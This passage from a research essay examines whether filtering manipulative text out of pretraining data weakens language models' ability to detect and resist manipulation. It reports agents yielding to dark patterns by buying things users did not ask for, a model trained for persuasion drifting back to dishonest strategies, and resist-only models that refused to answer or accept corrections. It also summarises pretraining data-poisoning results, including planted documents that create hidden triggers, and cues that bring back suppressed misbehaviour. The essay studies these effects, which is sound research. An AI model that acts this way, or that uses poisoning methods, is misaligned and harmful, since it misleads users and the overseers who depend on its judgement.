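Models that detect manipulation also seem to resist it in conversation. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. In the simulated market, the small open models were also among the easiest to exploit. Size made little difference in the fact-checking study, where RoBERTa and two much larger models of 7 and 8 billion parameters all lost 13 to 14 points of accuracy on average to randomly chosen techniques.

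By contrast, Cuvin and colleagues concluded from tests on deceptive websites that more capable models are more vulnerable. They compared four sizes of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, and varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before acting.

| Agent | Finished the task | Yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 43.8% |
| 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% |
| 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% |
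| 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% |
| Up to 2,048 | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| Up to 16,384 | 26.9% | 71.2% |

(These are from the appendix. The main text gives 38.5% for the smallest Qwen model and 37.6% for Gemini's lowest limit, which doesn't change the pattern.)

I doubt that the first part of this trend has much to do with susceptibility, because an agent that gets lost before the checkout page can't be tricked there. The smallest Qwen model neither finished the task nor yielded in at least 44% of attempts, and Gemini with the lowest limit did neither in at least 45%. These figures are minimums because an agent can do both, for instance by buying the right bouquet along with a vase nobody asked for. An extreme example from the same study is GLM-4.5V, which yielded only 6.7% of the time when it received nothing but the coordinates of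 the clickable elements, because it failed outright in the other 93.3% of attempts. Among Qwen models that could do a fair number of the tasks, yielding barely changed between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Gemini's result between 2,048 and 16,384 reasoning tokens is harder to explain away, because it finished fewer tasks but yielded more often. In the air fryer task, a pop-up urged the agent to secure "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With 256 tokens, the agent dismissed this as "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With about 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it, reasoned that the promotional language might be a sign of a worthwhile product, and bought Air Fryer B. The extra reasoning gave it more opportunities to persuade itself to buy. OpenAI's o3 didn't show a clear effect, yielding 67% of the time at low effort and 70% at high.

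So it is reasonable to guess that more capable models are better at resisting arguments and false advertising, but whether they are better at resisting deceptive design is an open question. All the agents in both studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may do better.

A model that resists lies can still be easy to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model in the simulated market, accepted the first offer it received every time in some conditions. Across the models, sellers who replied first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a seller could exploit them by replying quickly, without any persuasive language.

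### When the problem really is not noticing

That leaves the failures that a filter could plausibly make worse. Some of the agents on the deceptive websites simply missed what was happening. A site added a donation to the cart, and the agent neither removed it nor mentioned it. This is failing to notice, but it's hard to see what a text filter would have to do with it, because a donation in a cart contains no manipulative writing. What the agent needed was to check the cart. (People were bad at this as well, and yielded to hidden additions of this kind in 54.5% of attempts.)

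Other agents treated a manipulative message as information. One compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90. The site advertised the second as reduced from $1,669.99, and the agent chose it as the better value. A more suspicious shopper would know that shops sometimes invent the old price. A model might learn this from reading thousands of dishonest adverts, but those adverts don't disclose that the old price is invented. It seems more likely to learn it from consumer advice, news reports and people complaining online, all of which a narrow filter would keep.

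Recognition protects agents best against fake popularity and false urgency. When a second model pointed out the suspect element, agents yielded to fake popularity less than half as often as before, and to false urgency less than a fifth as often. The warnings helped much less against misleading questions and obstacles that take several steps to get around. Fake popularity and false urgency are also the dark patterns most like ordinary manipulative text, since they consist mainly of claims such as "everyone is buying this" or "only 2 left". Losing the ability to recognize this kind of manipulation would therefore matter, even though agents that have the ability often fail to use it unprompted.

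## Whether later training or the prompt can replace what was filtered out

Filtering would do little harm if developers could teach a model about manipulation afterwards. They could show it a small amount of labeled manipulative text, train it to maintain its position in an argument, or explain manipulative tactics in its prompt.

No published study of these methods seems to have started from a model pretrained without manipulative text. Nearly all used finished models that had presumably been trained on plenty of it, so they measure what teaching adds to exposure, not whether teaching can replace it. The earlier evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning did not close the detection gap that Longpre and colleagues found on DynaHate, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* made good use of information about a removed subject when the prompt supplied it.

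### Labeling text during pretraining

An alternative to filtering is to label the bad text, much as Li and colleagues did with their safety verdicts. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tried this in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They cut a web-heavy corpus into 2,000-token passages and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more. They put a line such as "This is a toxic post" in front of most of these, and a line marking the text as non-toxic in front of most passages that scored below 0.1. For comparison, they trained other models on the unchanged corpus and on a version with the toxic passages replaced by non-toxic ones.

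The detection test used four questions about each text, such as whether it was offensive or an intentional insult. The models had 32 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The table gives the average AUC, where guessing scores 50.

| Model and amount of training | Unchanged | Toxic passages replaced | Passages labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million parameters, shorter | 50.6 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
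| 357 million, longer | 50.0 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| 1.3 billion, shorter | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.9 |
| 1.3 billion, longer | 53.8 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| 8.3 billion, longer | 54.7 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

The smaller models barely beat guessing, so their results can't show which method works better. In the largest model, labeling the toxic passages raised the score for detecting offensive text by seven points over leaving them unlabeled, and replacing them raised it by six. The model trained without those passages therefore did about as well as the one trained on them with labels. Prabhumoye and colleagues suspect that toxic sentences are more unexpected to a filtered model, which would make them stand out. Rathi and Radford give a similar explanation for why a model that lacks medical knowledge can learn to refuse medical questions.

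This doesn't contradict the losses that Longpre and colleagues measured, because replacing 4% of a corpus is a light filter, and their light filters caused losses of less than 1%. Prabhumoye and colleagues reported an 8% loss in detection when they dropped 2.5% of documents without replacing them, but their model had 357 million parameters. If the unfiltered version scored about 50, like the other models of that size, an 8% loss would put the filtered version at 46, which is worse than guessing and probably noise.

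The labels did much more to reduce toxic output. With 25 attempts per prompt, the largest ordinary model wrote something toxic for 35% of prompts. Replacing the toxic passages cut this to 28% and labeling them cut it to 30%, but putting the non-toxic label in front of the prompt cut the labeled model's rate to 11%. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls the prompt can instead use the toxic label to elicit toxic text. A corpus that labeled propaganda would give the same control to whoever ran the model.

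### Small doses of labeled falsehoods

A cheaper way to expose a model to bad text is to add a little of it in fine-tuning. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) call this model immunization in their position paper *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They argue that a model trained on cleaned data has never seen certain falsehoods and hasn't learned to reject them. They propose fine-tuning on false claims that are explicitly labeled false and paired with corrections. They warn that using the claims without the labels would poison the model.

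One experiment mixed 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, so the claims made up 5% of the examples. Across four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the share of 200 new false claims that the models rejected rose from 46% to 76%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, rose from 40% to 52%, and general knowledge scores fell by only half a point.

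In one model, larger doses of false claims raised the rejection rate from 47.5% with none to 64.5% at a 2% dose, 79% at 5% and 85% at 20%, but at 20% the model's general knowledge score had fallen by about three points. Protection also carried over to other subjects, though less strongly. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political ones.

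Raza and colleagues did not measure how often the treated models rejected true claims. Every claim in the fine-tuning data and in the rejection test was false, so a model could do well on both by learning to contradict whatever it is told. The TruthfulQA gain does little to rule this out, because a habit of contradicting popular beliefs would also raise that score. The researchers list excessive refusal among the risks and leave it to future work.

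A better design pairs each falsehood with something genuine. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices, such as bogus payment requests, and to do as asked in 249 genuine ones. Across three training runs, this made the models less likely to act on real scam messages and debunked claims that they had not seen before. The harm to performance on legitimate tasks differed between the models. The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't first ask the model to rate the message's credibility, and in one model it then varied from run to run.

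### Naming the bad habit while training on it

Models often learn a bad habit along with a useful skill from fine-tuning data. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this. Every training example includes an instruction asking for the bad habit, and the instruction is left out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, which normally teaches a model to use both. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

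A second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), applied the method to persuasive writing in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried adding during training, such as one asking for a very mean and disrespectful response, made the model less abusive than one trained without them and only told to behave well when tested. Its replies were also slightly more persuasive, according to the model used to grade them.

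They also studied the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, which is closer to the failures of resistance in the previous section. They trained a small model on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training examples reduced this tendency on new problems. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, so the method is sensitive to small changes in wording.

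None of this trains a model to detect manipulation. It would let developers fine-tune on manipulative text with less risk that the model starts writing that way, but it seems to depend on the model already knowing what the instruction refers to. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best elicited an unwanted behavior before training were usually the best at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues taught a model invented associations, such as that "Alice" writes in capitals, and found that an instruction relying on such an association worked only once the model had learned it. An instruction to write manipulatively might therefore have little effect on a model with no clear idea of what manipulative writing is. A narrow filter would leave in descriptions of manipulation, which might be enough to give the model that idea,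 but nobody seems to have tested this.

The blocked habit can also come back, and a manipulator who happened on the right cue could trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models whose fine-tuning data led them to claim to be Hitler. Adding a training instruction to answer as a well-known 20th-century person might have done stopped this completely in ordinary use, but repeating the instruction brought it back 90% of the time, and paraphrases could also bring it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts restored more of a suppressed habit when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction had produced. Moving the method to an earlier stage of training doesn't remove the weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up token as the label for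 bad behavior, and prompts containing the token still raised the rate of misbehavior, often even when they negated the instruction.

### Training a model to hold its ground

Developers can also train resistance directly. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, argue about trivia questions. The models were instructed to use logic, emotion or credibility. At each turn, the researchers generated several possible replies and scored each by how many correct answers it led to later in the argument. They then trained models with direct preference optimization to favor the higher-scoring replies.

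Three versions of each model were trained, one only on cases where it should resist a wrong argument, one only on cases where it should accept a right one, and one on an equal mix. The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The first column is how often an opponent talked it into misinformation. The next two are its accuracy when someone challenged a right answer and when someone corrected a wrong one.

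| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right answer challenged | Wrong answer corrected | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training has the best score of the three in the misinformation column, but the resulting model almost never accepted a correction. This is because the model's earlier answer was right and the challenge was wrong in every training example, so it could always succeed by keeping its answer, without weighing any argument. The researchers also picked the best version using a development set that contained only such cases, which would have favored stubbornness again. Some training runs produced models that refused to answer at all, so average accuracy before any challenge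 fell from 73% to 44%.

The trade-off is clearer in Mistral-7B, the smallest model. Training it only to resist persuasion raised its accuracy by 39 points when its right answers were challenged, but lowered it by 43 points when its wrong answers needed correcting. The model became less willing to change its answers, but no better at telling good arguments from bad. Balanced training raised its overall accuracy from 45% to 56% by adding cases where it should change its answer.

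Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether a balanced model changed its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the rival one predicted its choice in 96% of cases, while the confidence of the other speaker's tone had no significant effect. This is encouraging for filtering, because this kind of resistance relies on knowing facts rather than rhetoric, and a narrow filter would leave the facts in place. Training on one-sided propaganda might even weaken this resistance by making false answers seem likelier, as the partisan text did to Feng and colleagues' models. But the finding comes from trivia questions, which have settled answers, and it may not extend to a sales pitch or an appeal to guilt.

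*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) keeps this distinction by building one training set that rewards only refusing misinformation and another that also rewards accepting valid corrections.

What a developer teaches a model may not last if more training follows. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, to make a model more persuasive, with test cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. This training could weaken the model's ability to detect fabricated claims. The researchers first taught the model honest strategies with demonstrations built from 200 cases, but it quickly returned to dishonest ones as the reinforcement learning continued. The same could happen to lessons about manipulation.

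### Explaining the tactics in the prompt

More elaborate prompts help models detect propaganda techniques only a little. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested several kinds of prompt on six techniques from the 2019 news corpus. GPT-4's macro F1 was 0.13 with instructions alone, 0.15 with one worked example and 0.16 when it first wrote out relevant background knowledge. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 with the same prompts. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.67.

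Definitions in the prompt seem to matter more than examples. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which covers propaganda among other passage-marking tasks, compared prompts on a development set. Removing the annotation guidelines lowered F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding five examples to the original prompt raised Llama's score to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 0.21.

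Prompts have helped more with a different task, judging whether claims are true. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, including appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They put a summary in the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, which then rated 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its training data ended. The summary raised the AUC from 0.68 to about 0.82. If the ratings are normally distributed with equal variance, d' rose from about 0.7 to 1.3. The gain in believability ratings was larger for claims about which the model reported no relevant knowledge.

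The model may have learned less from the briefing than the gain suggests. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the model may have become better at telling the two styles apart. The model also had to name the strategies it saw before rating a claim, which it didn't have to do without the briefing.

Describing persuasion strategies in the prompt could also backfire. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given only the strategies, it trusted true claims less but did not trust false claims any less, which halved the gap in trust between them. The descriptions had made the model distrust rhetoric in general. Adding an instruction that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false reversed this effect and widened the gap to more than twice its original size.

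Kanaan and colleagues tested whether warnings change what models do. They gave models false and genuine notices from the same fictional organizations, along with a user's request and tools for actions such as making payments and sending messages. The models first rated each notice's credibility. The d' columns below are calculated from the other four, counting action on a genuine notice as a hit and action on a false one as a false alarm.

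| Model | Acted on false notices | With warning | Acted on genuine notices | With warning | d' | d' with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | not defined | not defined |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

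The warning cut harmful actions significantly in four of the five models, but no model's actions distinguished misleading notices from genuine ones any better. d' fell in all four models where it can be calculated, although with 196 notices of each kind, any one of these drops could be chance. With the warning, Gemini avoided most of the harm but also failed to act on just over half of the genuine notices. Adding examples of misleading notices with refutations did no better than the plain warning.

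The credibility ratings, however, did become more discriminating, so the lesson about what to distrust had some effect, but the models didn't act on it. Without any warning, they acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Reminding Gemma-2-9B of its own rating worked much better than the warning, cutting harmful actions from 83% to 56%.

### The comparison with vaccines

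The vaccine comparison comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in the 1960s that a mild dose of an opposing argument could protect people against a stronger one. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) applies the idea to prompts and describes the dose as a warning that a persuasive attack is coming, together with a refutation given in advance. In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Papageorgis compared two kinds of refutation, one of the same arguments people would later face and one of different arguments.

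That comparison matters because nobody can refute every argument in advance. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found robust effects from inoculation messages, including protection against arguments the messages had never mentioned. Newer work, known as prebunking, teaches people about manipulation techniques instead of refuting particular claims. One field trial showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating and emotional language.

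Studies disagree on whether prebunking improves judgment. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that prebunking made people trust misinformation less (an effect size of −0.36) and real information more (0.20), a pattern that general suspicion can't produce. But *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that playing the game from the first section made people more likely to call tweets false and hardly any better at telling true from false. This agrees with the re-analysis that Seabrooke and colleagues describe.

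Other large trials have found small or inconsistent gains. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one treatment made people slightly better at judging false statements in favor of delaying climate action (an effect size of 0.11) but no better at judging the other three kinds of statement. Guo and colleagues also tested their briefing on people, in an experiment with 749 Americans across five conditions. The briefing had no significant effect on the main measure of discernment, but it helped with unfamiliar claims and did not change trust in true claims. So it is possible to teach people about manipulation without making them cynical, but the benefit is modest.

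The analogy between people and models is limited in several ways. The adults in these trials had seen advertising and political spin all their lives, so neither the trials nor the studies of models tested a learner who had never encountered manipulation. A briefing in a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but further training may undo the change. Inoculation prompting is not much like a vaccine, because it keeps a model from picking up a bad habit but doesn't protect it from others who have that habit.

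The inoculation analogy is also a weak argument for leaving raw propaganda in pretraining data. McGuire gave people weakened arguments along with refutations, while a propaganda leaflet in a web crawl is at full strength and usually has no refutation attached. The closest equivalent to McGuire's method in a training corpus is a history lesson about the leaflet, which a narrow filter would keep.

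## How far the toxicity results carry over to manipulative text

The best evidence that filtering weakens detection concerns toxic text. It applies to manipulative text only if models learn both kinds of text in similar ways and filters remove them in similar ways.

### Ordinary words, and facts outside the text

Toxicity and manipulation both depend on how ordinary words are used. According to Rathi and Radford, this is why a model that has seldom read toxic text has trouble recognizing it. Their explanation should apply even more strongly to manipulation, which has no equivalent of slurs. If they are right, filtering could harm a model's ability to detect manipulation at least as much as its ability to detect toxicity.

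But some manipulation can't be recognized from the wording alone. "Only three seats left" is useful information on one booking site and a lie on another. The toxicity results are a poor guide to this kind of manipulation, because recognizing it depends on knowing the facts, in this case how many seats are left, rather than on familiarity with such lines.

The toxicity studies also provide no direct evidence about resistance. An insult isn't an attempt to make its reader believe or do something, so the studies had no equivalent of testing whether a model can be talked out of a correct answer.

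Welbl and colleagues measured something close to detection, and their result suggests that making toxic text unfamiliar to a model does limited damage to its ability to detect it. Their strictest filter kept 22% of C4. On the web pages that Perspective rated most toxic, the filtered model's loss was 3.52, compared with 2.62 for the unfiltered model, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens instead of 14. On the least toxic pages, the loss was 2.47, compared with 2.30. Yet a small toxicity classifier trained on the filtered model's activations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one trained on the unfiltered model's.

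### Whether manipulation is harder to label

The agreement figures don't clearly support the common objection to the analogy, that people can agree on what is toxic but not on what is manipulative. Welbl and colleagues' raters judged whether text written by models was toxic, and their agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Jose and colleagues' three experts reached 0.86 when they judged whether whole news articles were propaganda. The materials and measures differ, so these numbers don't show that propaganda is easier to label, but they do show that toxicity isn't easy to label. The very low agreement on propaganda techniques came from marking exact passages, which a filter that drops whole documents doesn't have to do.

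Classifier results support the same conclusion. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into three groups for each of five kinds of harm. Safe pages are unrelated to the harm, topical pages discuss it neutrally, as a news report or academic study would, and toxic pages promote it. "Toxic" here covers more than rude or hateful language. The category closest to propaganda is ideological harm, which includes health disinformation, political radicalization and pseudoscience.

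The researchers prompted GPT-4o to do the sorting and tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labeled. They then used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a model small enough to run over a whole corpus. The table shows how well each picked out the toxic pages.

| Kind of harm | Prompt: precision | Prompt: recall | HarmFormer: precision | HarmFormer: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
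| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ideological | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Ideological harm was hard to find, but so were hate and violence, and HarmFormer did worse on those. HarmFormer's scores also measure its agreement with the prompt rather than with people. If it catches 57% of the ideological harm that the prompt catches, and the prompt catches 57% of what experts would label, HarmFormer may catch as little as a third of what experts would label.

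The labeling problem is probably worse for the everyday manipulation that none of these categories cover. Experts can agree on whether an article from a propaganda outlet is manipulative, but they might agree much less about a charity appeal, a sermon or a breakup letter.

### Where manipulation turns up, and who describes it

Manipulation also appears in a lot of writing that no developer would want to remove. Campaign speeches appeal to fear, and Iago spends much of *Othello* persuading a man that his wife is unfaithful, while the audience knows he is lying. A developer could remove forum abuse from a corpus much more thoroughly than manipulation. Filtering should therefore harm a model's ability to detect manipulation less than its ability to detect toxicity, but the benefits should also be smaller.

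Advertising is a partial exception, because much of it never reaches a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined the automated adverts that fill slots on other people's pages. Common Crawl, the usual source of web text, saves a page's code before these adverts load, so it records an empty slot. Sales copy on a shop's own pages does get in, though Mendu and colleagues found fewer shopping sites in C4 and FineWeb, a newer web corpus, than in the raw crawl, which they attribute to the two corpora's quality filters.

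Another supposed difference is that people write a great deal about manipulation, so a model trained on filtered data could still learn from descriptions of it. Mendu and colleagues ran their prompt over a million pages from each of three sources, which allows a rough check. The table gives the share of all pages.

| Source | Ideological harm: promoted | Ideological harm: discussed | Hate and violence: promoted | Hate and violence: discussed |
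|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

There are three or four pages discussing ideological harm for every page promoting it, so a narrow filter that removed only the promotion would leave most of the discussion in the data. But toxic content is also widely described, and the ratio for hate and violence is even higher, between 6 and 12. Longpre and colleagues still measured losses in toxicity detection after filtering, although their filter may have removed many of the descriptions too.

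### What a filter leaves

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a training corpus is manipulative, so the figures in this calculation are assumptions. Take a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, 2% of it manipulative. That is 20 billion manipulative tokens and 980 billion honest ones. A filter that catches 80% of the manipulative text removes 16 billion tokens of it and leaves 4 billion. If the filter also wrongly flags 5% of the honest text, it removes 49 billion honest tokens. Only a quarter of what it removes is manipulative:

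16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 0.25

The next table varies the two error rates for the same imaginary corpus.

| Manipulative text caught | Honest text wrongly flagged | Manipulative tokens left | Honest tokens removed | Manipulative share of what is removed | Manipulative share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 billion | 10 billion | 62% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 5% | 4 billion | 49 billion | 25% | 0.4% |
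| 95% | 5% | 1 billion | 49 billion | 28% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.2 billion | 196 billion | 9% | 0.03% |

Even a very good classifier has this problem, because honest text is so much more common. Jose and colleagues built a propaganda classifier with an F1 of 0.98. Suppose that means it catches 98% of propaganda and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, and that it works as well on a web crawl as on news. It would then remove 19.6 billion manipulative tokens and 19.6 billion honest ones from this corpus.

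The filtered trillion-token corpus would still contain four billion tokens of manipulative text. In the Harvard team's 4chan experiment, the corpora held 20 to 26 billion tokens in total, and steering worked best at detoxifying the model whose corpus included about 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts. The filtered corpus would therefore contain about twice as much manipulative text as that corpus contained 4chan text.

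Its share of the corpus would be far smaller, though, at 0.4% against 10%, and it is unclear whether the amount or the share matters more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* cites work in which 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger regardless of model or corpus size, which suggests that the amount matters. The superposition argument behind the 4chan experiment suggests that the share matters, because a model gives more room to common features. Both could matter, in which case the text that a filter misses might be enough to teach a model what manipulation looks like but not enough to make the habit easy to correct later.

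Even a small share of the pretraining data can affect a model's behavior. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens written by a simulated attacker. They tried four attacks, and three still had a measurable effect after the usual post-training. One of these planted text that promoted certain products or false answers to factual questions, and the models came to favor them without any special trigger in the prompt. For example, one model generated the false claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California in reply to a user.

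The filtered corpus above would contain four times that share of manipulative text. But Zhang and colleagues repeated a small set of claims many times in chats between a user and an assistant, while the leftover manipulative text would have thousands of different aims. The effect may also fade more than their results suggest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports a similar test with the same 0.1% share. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text raised preference for the favored company from 52.5% to 71.5% after pretraining. After instruction tuning, preference was 54.0% in the poisoned model and 51.3% in a clean one.

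These experiments measured models' preferences, not their ability to recognize propaganda. They are good evidence that propaganda would still influence a model if the filter missed some of it, but only indirect evidence that the missed text would preserve the model's ability to detect propaganda.

### What a filter wrongly removes

Much of the honest text that a filter removes by mistake could be text that explains manipulation. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that merely reported somebody's hateful or harmful statements. Gligorić and colleagues found that classifiers of short posts also confuse use with description.

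The damage may still be modest when a classifier has learned the distinction. HarmFormer would correctly flag about 0.34% of FineWeb pages for ideological harm (57% of the 0.6% that contain it). With a precision of 0.64, it would wrongly flag another 0.19%. Even if all the wrongly flagged pages were neutral discussions, they would be less than a tenth of the 2.1% of pages that discuss ideological harm. HarmFormer would wrongly flag more pages in practice, because its test set had a smaller share of safe pages than the web does, but the extra pages would mostly be unrelated to ideological harm.

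Filtering by subject does far more damage to description. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) at Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, describe in *TildeOpen LLM* a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. They believe it is the first published case of a developer filtering out state propaganda before training. They first blocked web domains linked to propaganda, including those under EU sanctions. One blocked group, the Pravda network, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into the training data of language models.

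Blocking known sources avoids most of the labeling problem, since nobody has to judge each page. But Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic, then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This must also have removed Russian-language histories of the war that contradict the propaganda, and text by gay Russians as well as text attacking them. The training data still covered the same subjects in other languages, which may have reduced the loss. The researchers compared the model with others on grammar, reading, general knowledge and translation, but do not seem to have tested whether it recognizes propaganda. They also had no otherwise identical model trained without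 the filtering to compare it with.

State media supply a substantial share of the web text in languages such as Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, so source blocking can also leave much less text to train on in those languages.

The toxicity studies suggest that filtering may remove more writing by or about some groups than others. With Welbl and colleagues' filters, loss rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors, though the unfiltered model had performed almost equally on the two. Loss also rose more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. African-American English already accounts for only 0.07% of C4's documents.

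Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a common word list removes more sentences about women than about men. It removed a smaller share of sentences about women from formerly colonized countries or minorities (3.0%) than about Western women. Some of this difference reflects what the sentences were about, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose sentences the filters removed was pornographic actor. They also found that harm classifiers flag quite different text. Of the sentences that one popular classifier flagged, another flagged only 36%.

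A manipulation filter would make different mistakes from a toxicity filter, and these studies are not enough to predict them in detail. It would be most likely to wrongly remove writing by people who argue passionately about their own treatment, such as campaigners and members of persecuted groups, because they use a lot of loaded language and appeals to fear, which may be entirely justified.

### The missing experiment

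A direct test would pretrain the same model on four versions of one corpus:

- The unfiltered version keeps everything.
- The random version loses pages chosen by lot.
- The narrow version loses manipulative text but keeps text that describes manipulation.
- The broad version loses both.

The broad filter would remove the most text, so the researchers should also drop random pages from the narrow version until the random, narrow and broad versions have all lost the same amount. Comparing the unfiltered and random models would then show the effect of having less text, comparing random and narrow would show what examples of manipulation contribute, and comparing narrow and broad would show what descriptions of it contribute. If the worry about naive models is right only for broad filters, the narrow model should match the random one and the broad model should do worse.

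The filter would have to be much better than HarmFormer. If it missed most of the manipulative text, the narrow model would look unharmed because so little had been removed from its training data. Combining blocked sources with a classifier, and having people check samples of the remaining text, would at least show how much the filter had missed.

All four models would then receive identical post-training. The researchers should test them before and after it, because post-training data about scams or flattery could hide a gap left by pretraining. They should also test the models' general knowledge, since a broad filter could make a model easier to mislead just by removing text about history.

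A detection test needs to pair each manipulative text with an honest one on the same subject, so that models can't succeed by recognizing the topic. Half the manipulative texts should be subtle. The results should include hit rates and false-alarm rates so that readers can calculate d', and a probe could show whether a model represents manipulation that it fails to report. A resistance test should start with questions the models answer correctly, then have another speaker push them toward a wrong answer using guilt, false urgency or false claims that the answer is popular. In an equal number of cases, the speaker should correct a wrong answer with good reasons, so that stubbornness doesn't count as resistance.

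### How many test items and training runs

The effect will probably be small. If 2% of the corpus is manipulative and another 6% describes manipulation, roughly the ratio Mendu and colleagues found for ideological harm, the broad filter would remove 8% of the text. Toxicity filters that removed 5% to 14% of C4 lowered toxicity detection by about 1% to 1.6%. The test should therefore be able to detect a drop of about two points, such as from 85% of items judged correctly to 83%.

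The usual formula gives the number of items each model needs. It uses 1.96 for a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there, and 0.84 for an 80% chance of finding one that is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.83 × 0.17) / (0.85 − 0.83)² ≈ 5,300

Few tests of manipulation are this large. Kanaan and colleagues used 392 notices, and Guo and colleagues had their model rate 280 claims. By the same formula, a test with 200 items reliably detects only drops of about 11 points or more, so finding no difference on such a small test would be very weak evidence that none exists.

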